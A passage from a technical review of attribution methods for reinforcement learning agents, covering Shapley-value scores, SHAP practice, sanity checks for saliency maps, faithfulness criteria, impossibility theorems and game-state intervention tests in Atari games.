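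Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional scores for agents. They argue that a neural network tends to use every input to some degree, so marginal scores' guarantee of zero for unused features seldom matters, and that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. The argument about impossible states raises a real difficulty for marginal scores. The argument about unused features is less convincing, because a person looking for a shortcut needs to know whether a feature affects the network strongly or negligibly, and conditional scores can obscure that difference.

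Saying that an agent "uses" a feature can therefore mean two things. If the feature has a non-zero marginal score, the network's output responds to it, though possibly only in combinations that never occur. A non-zero conditional score means that the feature carries information about what the agent will do, possibly only because it is correlated with something else. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the ball would have a non-zero conditional score even if the network responded only to the paddle. Under the marginal treatment, an unused feature always scores zero, by nullity, but a feature that the network does use can also score zero if it raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others, so that the effects average out.

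### Learning to predict the scores

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, so 8 features have 256 subsets and 36 features have about 69 billion. Each subset requires an average over all the states. Beechey and Şimşek therefore developed FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to predict the Shapley values.

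To explain behaviour, it needs two networks. The first learns the characteristic function. During training, the software hides a random subset of the features and the network tries to predict the action probabilities that the agent computed from the full state. Many states look the same once some features are missing, so the best it can do is to predict their average, which is exactly $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$. The second network outputs a score $\hat\phi^i$ for every feature at once. Its training minimises

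$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\tilde\pi_s^a(C) - \tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi^i(s,a;\theta)\Big|^2$$

over visited states, actions and subsets. In other words, the scores of the features in $C$ should add up to the change that knowing $C$ makes. If the program draws the subsets with suitable probabilities and the scores satisfy efficiency, the solution is the Shapley value. A final correction spreads any remaining gap equally over the features. Outcomes require a further network, which predicts the return of an agent that acts on partial information in one state and normally in all others.

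Beechey and Şimşek tested this on Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code and receives clues after each guess. Their smallest version has eight features and 53 states, so they could calculate the exact values. For outcomes, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 at all three stages, which estimate the behaviour under partial information, the return and the Shapley values. Errors at an early stage made later estimates less accurate. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, so features with similar scores could still be ranked wrongly.

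The experiments also included three larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features and up to at least 280 billion states. Training settled in all three after roughly a million updates per network, with no clear increase in updates as the game grew. Nobody can compute the exact scores at that size, so the accuracy of the learned scores is unknown. The second network's final loss was between 0.001 and 0.002, which shows only that its scores fit the first network's approximation. In one position from the largest version, the most recent guesses score highest, while the empty rows and a redundant first guess score close to zero. These scores are plausible for a competent player, but they don't show how large the error is.

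Beechey and Şimşek also eliminated the first network by replacing each average with one randomly drawn matching state. In the small game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as using the exact characteristic function. A learned model can also be updated while the agent is still training, whereas sampling methods have to start again whenever the policy changes.

### Ordinary SHAP practice

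Most engineers use the SHAP software package, which relies on marginal averaging. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes the package's general-purpose version, KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP selects subsets of features, fills in the missing features from a stored set of background states and runs the network on the result. It then fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the scores. The scores therefore depend on the background states as well as on the network.

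An agent with several action outputs has a separate set of scores for each one, and researchers have to combine them somehow. By linearity, explaining the sum of the outputs, as Bezold and colleagues did, gives zero to a feature with +0.3 for one compressor and −0.3 for another. Engelhardt and colleagues avoid this cancellation. They average the absolute scores over the sampled states, divide by the standard deviation $\sigma(a_i)$ of each action, and then average over the $A$ actions:

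$$\text{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{\text{FI}_{j,a_i}}{\sigma(a_i)}$$

where $\text{FI}_{j,a_i}$ is the average absolute score of feature $j$ for action $a_i$. The feature in the example now counts as important, but the result no longer shows which compressor it raises and which it lowers.

Averaging the signed scores over states would not help. Beechey and colleagues prove that SVERL's scores for behaviour average to zero over the states the agent visits, because Shapley values measure departures from an average and these departures cancel out. For the probability of turning right, for example, the road sign's direction scores 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

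When an agent never varies its actions, there is almost no variation for SHAP values to divide among the features. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) computed average absolute SHAP values for three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. One took the same action throughout the sampled episodes, and its scores were negligible. Low scores for every feature can therefore come from a policy that has collapsed into a single action. The features in this study are 16 numbers that a network extracts from the screen, so linking a high score to a ghost or a pellet takes further work.

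Discrete actions cause another problem, because averaging actions numbered 0, 1 and 2 can give 1.4, which is not an action. SVERL uses action probabilities instead. In *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference in estimated return between the best action and an alternative to features. This helps explain why an agent prefers one action to another, and it removes any effect that a feature has equally on both values. But the scores still explain value estimates, so they do not show how the agent would perform without the feature.

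### Causal assumptions and causal readings

Features often affect each other physically. In a robot arm, for example, the joint angles determine the hand's position. Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, trained an arm to move a lever to a chosen angle. They were surprised that the joint angles had such low SHAP scores, since three of the agent's four outputs move those joints. They suspected that the cause might be SHAP's assumption that features are independent.

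Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, followed this up with *causal SHAP*. Its characteristic function is

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_C = x_C)\big]$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the features in $C$ to their values, and everything that physically depends on them changes accordingly. A joint angle thus receives credit for its direct effect on the network and for its indirect effect through the position of the hand. The user has to specify which features influence which. The researchers put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the distances between hand and lever, and finally the current angle of the lever.

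They compared the two methods at three moments recorded on the real robot, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. KernelSHAP mostly gave more credit to the distances, which made up over half of the total for three of the four outputs during the pull. Causal SHAP generally shifted credit to the joint angles. At the grasp, however, it gave the lever's own angle the lowest score overall, which the researchers call curious because the arm needs the lever's position. They suspect that causal SHAP assigned some of the lever's credit to features earlier in the ordering. The software also required them to include links they knew to be absent or doubtful, such as an influence of the joints on the gripper.

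Remman and colleagues conclude that including domain knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition. This is useful for describing a physical system, but it makes the scores weaker evidence that the agent has learned that knowledge. The network was the same under both methods, and the scores for the joint angles rose because the researchers had placed those angles early in the ordering.

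SVERL contains no such causal model of the features. Beechey and colleagues warn that its scores are statistical and "do not reveal causal mechanisms" or the agent's internal reasoning. Their own work shows how easy it is to explain wrong scores convincingly. In 2023 they explained why the taxi's horizontal coordinate contributes less than its vertical one, and in 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two.

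They recommend treating any such explanation as a hypothesis and testing it. In a small version of Minesweeper, some unopened squares that hid mines received negative outcome scores, possibly because seeing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it. To test this, the researchers calculated how much each square contributes to the probability of opening it, and the scores for unopened squares were positive. This result supports the explanation but relies on the same kind of attribution. A more direct test would be to change what the agent sees at a square and count how often it then opens that square.

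## Tests of whether attributions reflect the trained network

A correctly computed attribution may still depend very little on what the network learned. To check, researchers scramble the network's weights and see whether the scores change, or remove high-scoring inputs and see whether the output changes. They also withhold a feature while an agent plays and measure how much reward the agent loses. These tests measure whether an attribution is faithful to the network rather than whether it seems plausible to people.

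### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *parameter randomisation test* for image classifiers. A map that explains what a network learned should change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. The test first randomises the output layer and computes a new map for the same image. It then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. On Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, this took 17 steps.

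After each step, the researchers compared the new map with the original. One of their measures was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The plain gradient changed substantially when the weights were randomized, as did Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it moves back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps mostly trace the outlines of objects, and Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

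The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when they used signed scores, but it stayed high when they used absolute values, and the bird in the photograph remained recognisable after several rounds of randomisation. This happens because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. Random weights scramble the gradient and its sign, but with a black baseline, bright pixels still tend to get large absolute scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation comes close to computing the same product in many common networks. A viewer who sees only absolute values can therefore mistake features of the input image for something the network learned.

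Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the labels. For handwritten digits, maps from guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still highlighted the digit, much as they did for a network trained on the correct labels. Reinforcement learning has no labels to shuffle, so the nearest equivalent would be to train an agent on shuffled rewards.

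The test matters for anyone who compares attributions during training. If a method's maps barely change when the network's weights are scrambled, they will probably also look much the same for an early and a late checkpoint, whatever the agent learned in between.

### Criticisms of the randomisation test

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. A map might therefore change because the randomised network has noisier gradients, even if the original map captured little of what the network had learned. The paper also notes that results depend on the randomisation technique.

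Another difficulty is that a network's architecture affects its output even when its weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that some untrained networks can remove noise from images because of how their layers are arranged. A map that stays much the same after the weights are scrambled may therefore correctly reflect the architecture. They argue that such a map is suitable only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, which excludes debugging a trained model.

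Passing the test proves little, because a map of random noise would also change at every step. Adebayo and colleagues present the test as a way to reject methods for particular tasks, and Huber and colleagues likewise say that it identifies approaches that do not work at all. Others read more into it, such as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which reports a low correlation after randomisation and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The low correlation shows that the maps depend on the weights, but the maps could still be misleading.

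### Randomised Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied the test to agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Each agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of every available action and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly.

The benchmark compared five perturbation methods, including the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA. The other three come from image classification:

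- *Occlusion sensitivity* slides a square of one colour across the frame and records how the value of the chosen action changes.
- *RISE* hides many random parts of the frame at once and gives a pixel a high score if the value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- *LIME* divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of patches and fits a simple model to the resulting values.

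The researchers randomised the agents' layers from the output downwards and compared maps for 1,000 states of each game. Most methods clearly depended on the learned weights. The blur method's maps, however, changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. Covering the spots in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. The maps depended much more on the output layer when the researchers scored only the chosen action instead of adding up the changes in all actions, so the fault lay in the scoring formula.

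LIME did well on two measures of similarity but badly on a third, which compares the edges within two maps. Huber and colleagues think the cause is the patches into which LIME divides each frame. A given frame gets the same patches whatever the network's weights are, so the borders between patches don't move. A method can therefore appear to fail because of how it draws its maps.

### Insertion and deletion

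An *insertion test* starts with a completely obscured frame and uncovers its pixels from highest score to lowest. If the map is faithful, the network's output should recover early, so a larger area under the output curve is better. A *deletion test* starts with the real frame and removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a smaller area is better.

Huber and colleagues used insertion because they considered deletion too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the frame. They obscured frames either with black or with random values, and measured either the value estimate for the chosen action, as a fraction of its value in the intact frame, or that action's advantage over the others. They also tested random maps for comparison. The average areas for Ms. Pac-Man were:

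| Method | Value, black | Value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion sensitivity | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When the test replaces pixels with black, occlusion sensitivity is best for the value estimate and SARFA is best for the advantage, but when it uses random values, both do worse than a random map. Both methods had used black to make their maps. Huber and colleagues also tried making the maps with grey for occlusion sensitivity and blurring for SARFA. Under random replacement, occlusion sensitivity's value score rose from 0.54 to 2.98 and SARFA's advantage score rose from −0.74 to 1.12, but under black replacement both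 methods fell to about the level of a random map.

No method did well on all four versions of the test, even though the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them by performance on these same versions. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps initially beat every method at identifying what matters for the advantage under random replacement. Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns, and LIME led on most measures there.

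Some of the disagreement between attribution methods is legitimate, because the value estimate and the advantage are different outputs. In the maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never highlighted the score display, while the other methods regularly did. The display helps an agent judge how good its situation is but is little help in choosing the best action.

The dependence of deletion tests on the replacement value is harder to justify. In the two-input controller, setting the forecast to zero lowered the lead for running the compressor from 0.495 to −0.5, but setting it to a typical value of 2 lowered the lead only to 0.464. Setting surplus pressure to zero raised the lead to 0.995, while setting it to 2 lowered the lead to −0.005. A deletion test that uses zeros therefore favours a map that ranks the forecast first, and one that uses 2 for both inputs favours a map that ranks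 pressure first, even though the controller and the maps are the same in both tests.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a similar sensitivity in a network that classifies breast scans. Gradient Attention Rollout had the smallest deletion area with black patches and Grad-CAM had the smallest with white ones, though both leads were within the margin of error. More importantly, no method clearly beat a random order with black patches. The areas ranged from 0.346 to 0.358, against 0.355 for a random order. The black value was far outside the normal range of the scans, so removing almost any patch probably disrupted the network. The researchers also tried attention masking, which avoids this problem by removing a patch from the network's calculations without putting anything in its place. The deletion area was then 0.512 for a random order and 0.336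 for the two best methods. Attention masking works only in networks built on attention.

### Criteria that rank explanations differently

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A faithfulness criterion might seem a good way to decide between them, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted criteria can contradict each other too. They consider three:

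- *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between the changes in output that the scores predict and the changes that actually occur. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the drop in output when only the top-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in output when someone removes the top-ranked features. Higher is better.

Their example is a model with four features that outputs 20 when all four are on. Switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. The table compares three explanations of this model, treating each explanation's two highest-scoring features as top-ranked.

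| Explanation | Scores of features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| E2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| E3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation highest. For example, E2 ranks above E3 on sufficiency but below it on comprehensiveness. The rankings conflict because the features interact, not because of measurement error, since every number is exact. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other three are on, but features 1 and 2 have almost no effect by themselves.

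Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria test different claims, and that the choice between them should depend on the claim the explanation is meant to support. For the compressor plant, an engineer who claims that the setpoint would change without the forecast should test this by removing the forecast, while one who claims that pressure is enough to determine the setpoint should keep only the pressure. If a study calls its attributions faithful without naming the claim, readers can't tell which kind of claim it means.

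### Importance and lost performance

Criteria of this kind compare outputs for single inputs. Engelhardt and colleagues instead tested whether a feature's SHAP importance predicts how much an agent's performance drops without it. They trained one agent in each of six simulated environments. In LunarLander the agent lands a spacecraft, and in the other five it makes a robot move forward quickly.

They first ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score, combined over the action outputs. Then, for each feature, they ran the agent for 100 episodes with that feature fixed at its average value. The table gives the correlation between a feature's importance and the agent's average return when that feature is fixed. A strongly negative correlation means that the return tends to be lower when a more important feature is fixed. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in returns that importance accounts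 for in a linear fit.

| Environment | Features | Correlation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 | 0.83 |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.83 | 0.69 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 | 0.47 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 | 0.31 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 | 0.28 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 | 0.001 |

SHAP importance is a good guide in two of the environments and a rough one in three others. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, it is useless because hiding any feature caused almost the same drastic loss.

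The researchers trained new Hopper agents, each without one feature, to find out whether the task itself requires every feature. The original agent had earned a return of about 3,660, and most of the new agents reached around 3,000 or more. The exceptions lacked the angle of the torso, the angle of the thigh or the rotation speed of the foot. The original agent therefore depended on features that another agent can manage without. Fixing a feature at its average also creates unfamiliar combinations of readings, which may account for part of the original agent's drop in return.

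Some features with low importance proved essential in other environments too. Without them the robot fell over, or the episode ended early because a reading left its permitted range. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that SHAP handles interactions between features poorly, and that this matters most where a small error can cause a fall.

A consumer credit example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how this could happen. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, ranking them below late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either one would lower the score by 4. Likewise, if a robot needs several readings together to stay upright, each may receive only a share of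 their joint effect, even though losing any one would make the robot fall. Averaging over 1,000 states may further obscure a reading's importance if it is vital only in the moments before a fall.

The effects of hiding features are not additive. Hiding several features together often caused a complete breakdown, even when each seemed dispensable on its own. An average return can also hide very different outcomes. Without the angle of its front tip, the Swimmer agent had either very good episodes or very bad ones. The tip's rotation speed is zero at both ends of a stroke, so the agent had to guess which side the tip was on, and when it guessed wrong, the robot stopped moving.

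The weak correlations are unlikely to come from imprecise SHAP estimates. Engelhardt and colleagues varied the number of background states and found that about five gave reasonably accurate estimates, and that choosing the states by clustering worked better than sampling them at random. They used 1,000 for the comparison with performance. SHAP values can therefore be numerically stable and still predict lost performance poorly.

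They also warn against reading sharp changes in SHAP scores over time as changes in importance. In Swimmer, the score of the tip's sideways speed for one motor drops from strongly positive to strongly negative at around step 10 of an episode, when the motor reverses direction. The SHAP scores for a motor must add up to the difference between its current action and its average action. When the motor reverses, that total changes sign, and the largest contribution normally changes with it. The tip's speed remains a large contributor throughout, always in the direction of the motor's action.

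### The impossibility theorems

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Two models with a single input show why this doesn't follow:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 3-2x & \text{if } x > 0.5\end{cases}$$

Both have an output of 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. With 0 as the baseline, model A has a slope of 1 along the whole path, so its integrated-gradients score at $x=1$ is 1. Model B rises with slope 4 for half the path and falls with slope −2 for the other half, and its score is

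$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 1$$

Any complete method with the same baseline gives models A and B a score of 1 at $x = 1$, because the single feature must account for the whole difference in output from the baseline. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises model A's output to 1.1 and lowers model B's to 0.8.

The reverse can also happen. A model that equals $3-5x$ for $x$ up to 0.5 and $x$ above that behaves exactly like model A near $x=1$. But its output at the baseline is 3, so its score is −2.

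Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and standard SHAP. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem makes two assumptions:

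- The feature can vary within a range around its current value, and the baseline or background distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the current input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size normally satisfy this.

Now suppose a user wants to decide from the scores whether a model behaves in one way near the input or in another, such as rising or falling. The *specificity* of the user's rule is the probability that it correctly keeps the first hypothesis when that is true. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it correctly switches to the second. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

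$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof generalises the example above to show that, whatever a model does near the input, changing its behaviour further away can give the feature any score.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether the problem arises outside such awkward models, in simple functions and ordinary trained networks. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$ with a randomly chosen $a$, the score and the slope differ in sign between a quarter and half of the time, under certain conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets, moved individual features by up to 10 percent of their range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether a feature should go up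 or down and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. The plain gradient and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. These networks were not reinforcement learning agents, so the size of the problem for trained policies remains unknown.

The theorem doesn't apply in several cases. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, and at $x=1$ it is 1 for model A and −2 for model B. It is unreliable for larger changes. For example, model B's gradient predicts that lowering $x$ to 0 would raise the output to 3, but the output falls to 0. The theorem also doesn't apply if the user knows the model is linear, or if the feature takes only a few distinct values.

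SVERL's conditional scores are not linear in this sense when features are correlated, since they can give 0.4 to a feature the model ignores. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, but that does not make them better at this task. With a single feature, the conditional score is still the output minus its average, so it is the same for models A and B if their averages agree.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly at the inputs of interest, as Bezold and colleagues did with the demand forecast. Sweeping a feature this way measures how the output responds to it, instead of inferring the response from a SHAP score.

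### The missing ground truth

None of these tests can compare an attribution with a known correct answer. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, built an emulator that could help. It is software that imitates the Atari 2600, a machine whose workings are completely known, so researchers can check whether an explanation of the machine is right. Both versions of the emulator matched an established one in every byte of memory and every pixel on 64 games.

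In an earlier experiment that used a similar idea, neuroscientists applied their standard methods to a simulated microprocessor, of the type the Atari's processor is based on. They found structure that looked meaningful but did not recover how the simulated chip was organised.

Gradient methods ordinarily cannot analyse a digital machine, because its outputs jump from one value to another and the gradient is zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues tested a new emulator that computes every output exactly but replaces the jumps with smooth approximations when it calculates gradients. They used Space Invaders, in which the joystick moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number. As an attribution, this would wrongly imply that the joystick has no effect. After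 they added a smooth approximation of the position, the gradient was nonzero only on the cannon. The gradient of the cannon's movement with respect to the joystick was +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which matches how the controls work.

The demonstration worked because the researchers already knew that the joystick moves the cannon, so they could recognise the zero as an error and correct the method. Nobody has such knowledge about a trained policy. Maier and colleagues state that they neither rank attribution methods nor study a learned agent. Their gradients describe the game machine, and even a complete account of the machine would not show which pixels a particular agent uses. Testing attributions for policies would likewise require an agent whose decision rule is known, such as a hand-written one.

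## Changing the game to test what a saliency map suggests

Researchers can test conclusions drawn from an agent's saliency maps even when nobody knows the agent's decision rule. If someone concludes from a map that the agent aims at a gap in a wall, they can move the gap and see whether the agent aims at its new position. After finding that researchers hardly ever ran such tests, Atrey and colleagues developed a method for running them, which they published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020.

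### A survey of 46 claims

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey et al., 2020) surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used gradient, blur, object-masking or attention maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, all of which interpreted a bright area of the map as what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour.

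Only three claims had further experimental support, and none of them relied on gradient or attention maps. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. They also inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest hadn't learned to surface for air. They watched it play and found that it died mainly of suffocation, not collisions.

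Some of the other claims were impossible to test as written. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Yang and colleagues described an agent in the racing game Enduro that "celebrates in advance." They based this on its saliency map, which shifted from the cars to the mileage display. It is hard to think of an observation that would show an agent had not misunderstood or celebrated something.

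Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every such claim into one form: *concept X is salient, so the agent has learned representation R, which results in behaviour B*. Their main example comes from Breakout, where a player who clears a column of bricks opens a tunnel to the space above the wall, and the ball can then bounce there and destroy many bricks quickly. Saliency maps of trained agents often highlight the tunnel, and people have taken this as evidence of a deliberate strategy. In the recommended form, this claim has three parts, each of which can turn out to be false: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to hit the ball toward it.

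### Editing the state instead of the pixels

A video game keeps an internal state, such as the coordinates of the ball and a list of the remaining bricks, and draws each frame from it. Blurring or masking part of a frame changes the picture directly and can produce one that the game would never draw. When an experimenter edits the state instead, the game draws the altered frame itself, so the ball, paddle and wall still look normal.

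Ordinary Atari emulators made such edits difficult. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, therefore rebuilt Breakout, Space Invaders and the maze game Amidar so that researchers can pause a game, change its state and resume play. Atrey and colleagues used this software and distinguished three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
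|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Unchanged | Mirroring the wall in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player to a new position |

In research on causation, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that accidentally changes something relevant besides its target, as a thick finger might press two keys at once. Whether an intervention is fat-hand depends on the concept being tested. Shifting the wall in Breakout preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the ball. The shift is therefore a clean test of whether an agent recognises tunnels, but a less clean test of whether it aims at them, because the best move may also have changed.

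For each case, Atrey and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They made gradient, blur and object-masking saliency maps of the same altered states, and scored each object by averaging saliency over a box around it.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues first shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, the area became fainter when the wall moved left and brighter when the wall moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. They then mirrored the wall alone, and later the wall, ball and paddle together, but the saliency maps did not mirror in either case. They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that the tunnel had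 merely formed where the network was sensitive. They show example heatmaps but give no measurements, so the size of the effect is unclear.

This result refutes the third of the four claims that people draw from attributions, that the agent has learned a relation that experts know. It does not count against the first claim, since the network may well have responded to the pixels at the original tunnel. The second claim, about behaviour, remains open because the researchers compared saliency maps with each other and did not measure where the agent sent the ball.

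Tosch and colleagues did measure that, with an agent trained by a different algorithm, PPO. For one brick at a time, they removed all the others in its column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel, and counted the steps until the agent cleared the brick. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have cleared the brick quickly in many columns, and about equally fast on the left and right. This agent cleared the brick in one central column very quickly and a few nearby bricks somewhat more slowly, while most of the rest took about equally long. It hit the ball to predictable places whatever the layout of the wall. This is stronger evidence against deliberate tunnelling than the change in the maps.

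### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the player travels along the lines of a grid, earns points for each new segment and avoids five enemies. Saliency maps of the agent often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might use the score to guide its route, since the game unfolds the same way every time and the agent could infer from the score how far along it was.

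They tested this by changing the number on the display in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals;
- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and reducing it at every step.

They ran 50 samples and recorded the first 1,000 steps. The agent's reward changed under all four interventions, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score over time was nearly the same as in normal play. For each intervention, they correlated the change in reward with the change in object saliency over time. The correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so saliency accounted for at most about 7.5 percent of the variation in reward.

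Atrey and colleagues describe these correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one intervention, but in their own results for object saliency, only the fixed score gave an insignificant correlation. Neither claim about significance is reliable, because the p-values appear to treat 1,000 successive time steps as independent observations. The researchers also set saliency to zero after a death and held the reward constant, which could create some correlation by itself. The important finding is that the relationship is weak, whether or not it differs from zero.

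The experiment supports the second claim, that behaviour depends on the feature, because changing the score changed how well the agent played. The map had correctly highlighted an input that matters. But the result contradicts the assumption behind the fourth claim, that saliency and the quality of play change together, since an agent can start playing badly while its map stays the same. The result also counts against the third claim, because a person who understands Amidar would keep playing normally if the score display broke.

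A saliency map can be accurate and still give no sign of the collapse in performance. Suppose an agent turns left when the last digit of the score is even, turns right when it is odd, and guesses when the digit is hidden. Hiding the digit changes the action probabilities by the same amount whatever the digit is, so the saliency is constant. Replacing the digits with random ones would still send the agent the wrong way half the time. Saliency measures how strongly the output depends on the display, but the agent's success also depends on whether the display shows the right number.

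### The enemies in Amidar

From watching the maps, the researchers thought that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This would fit an agent that has learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. To check, they recorded each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player over 1,000 frames. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that closer enemies are more salient.

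| Enemy | Object masking, normal play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, normal play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for the second enemy is probably a misprint for about −0.03, because a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames could not have the reported p-value of 0.35.

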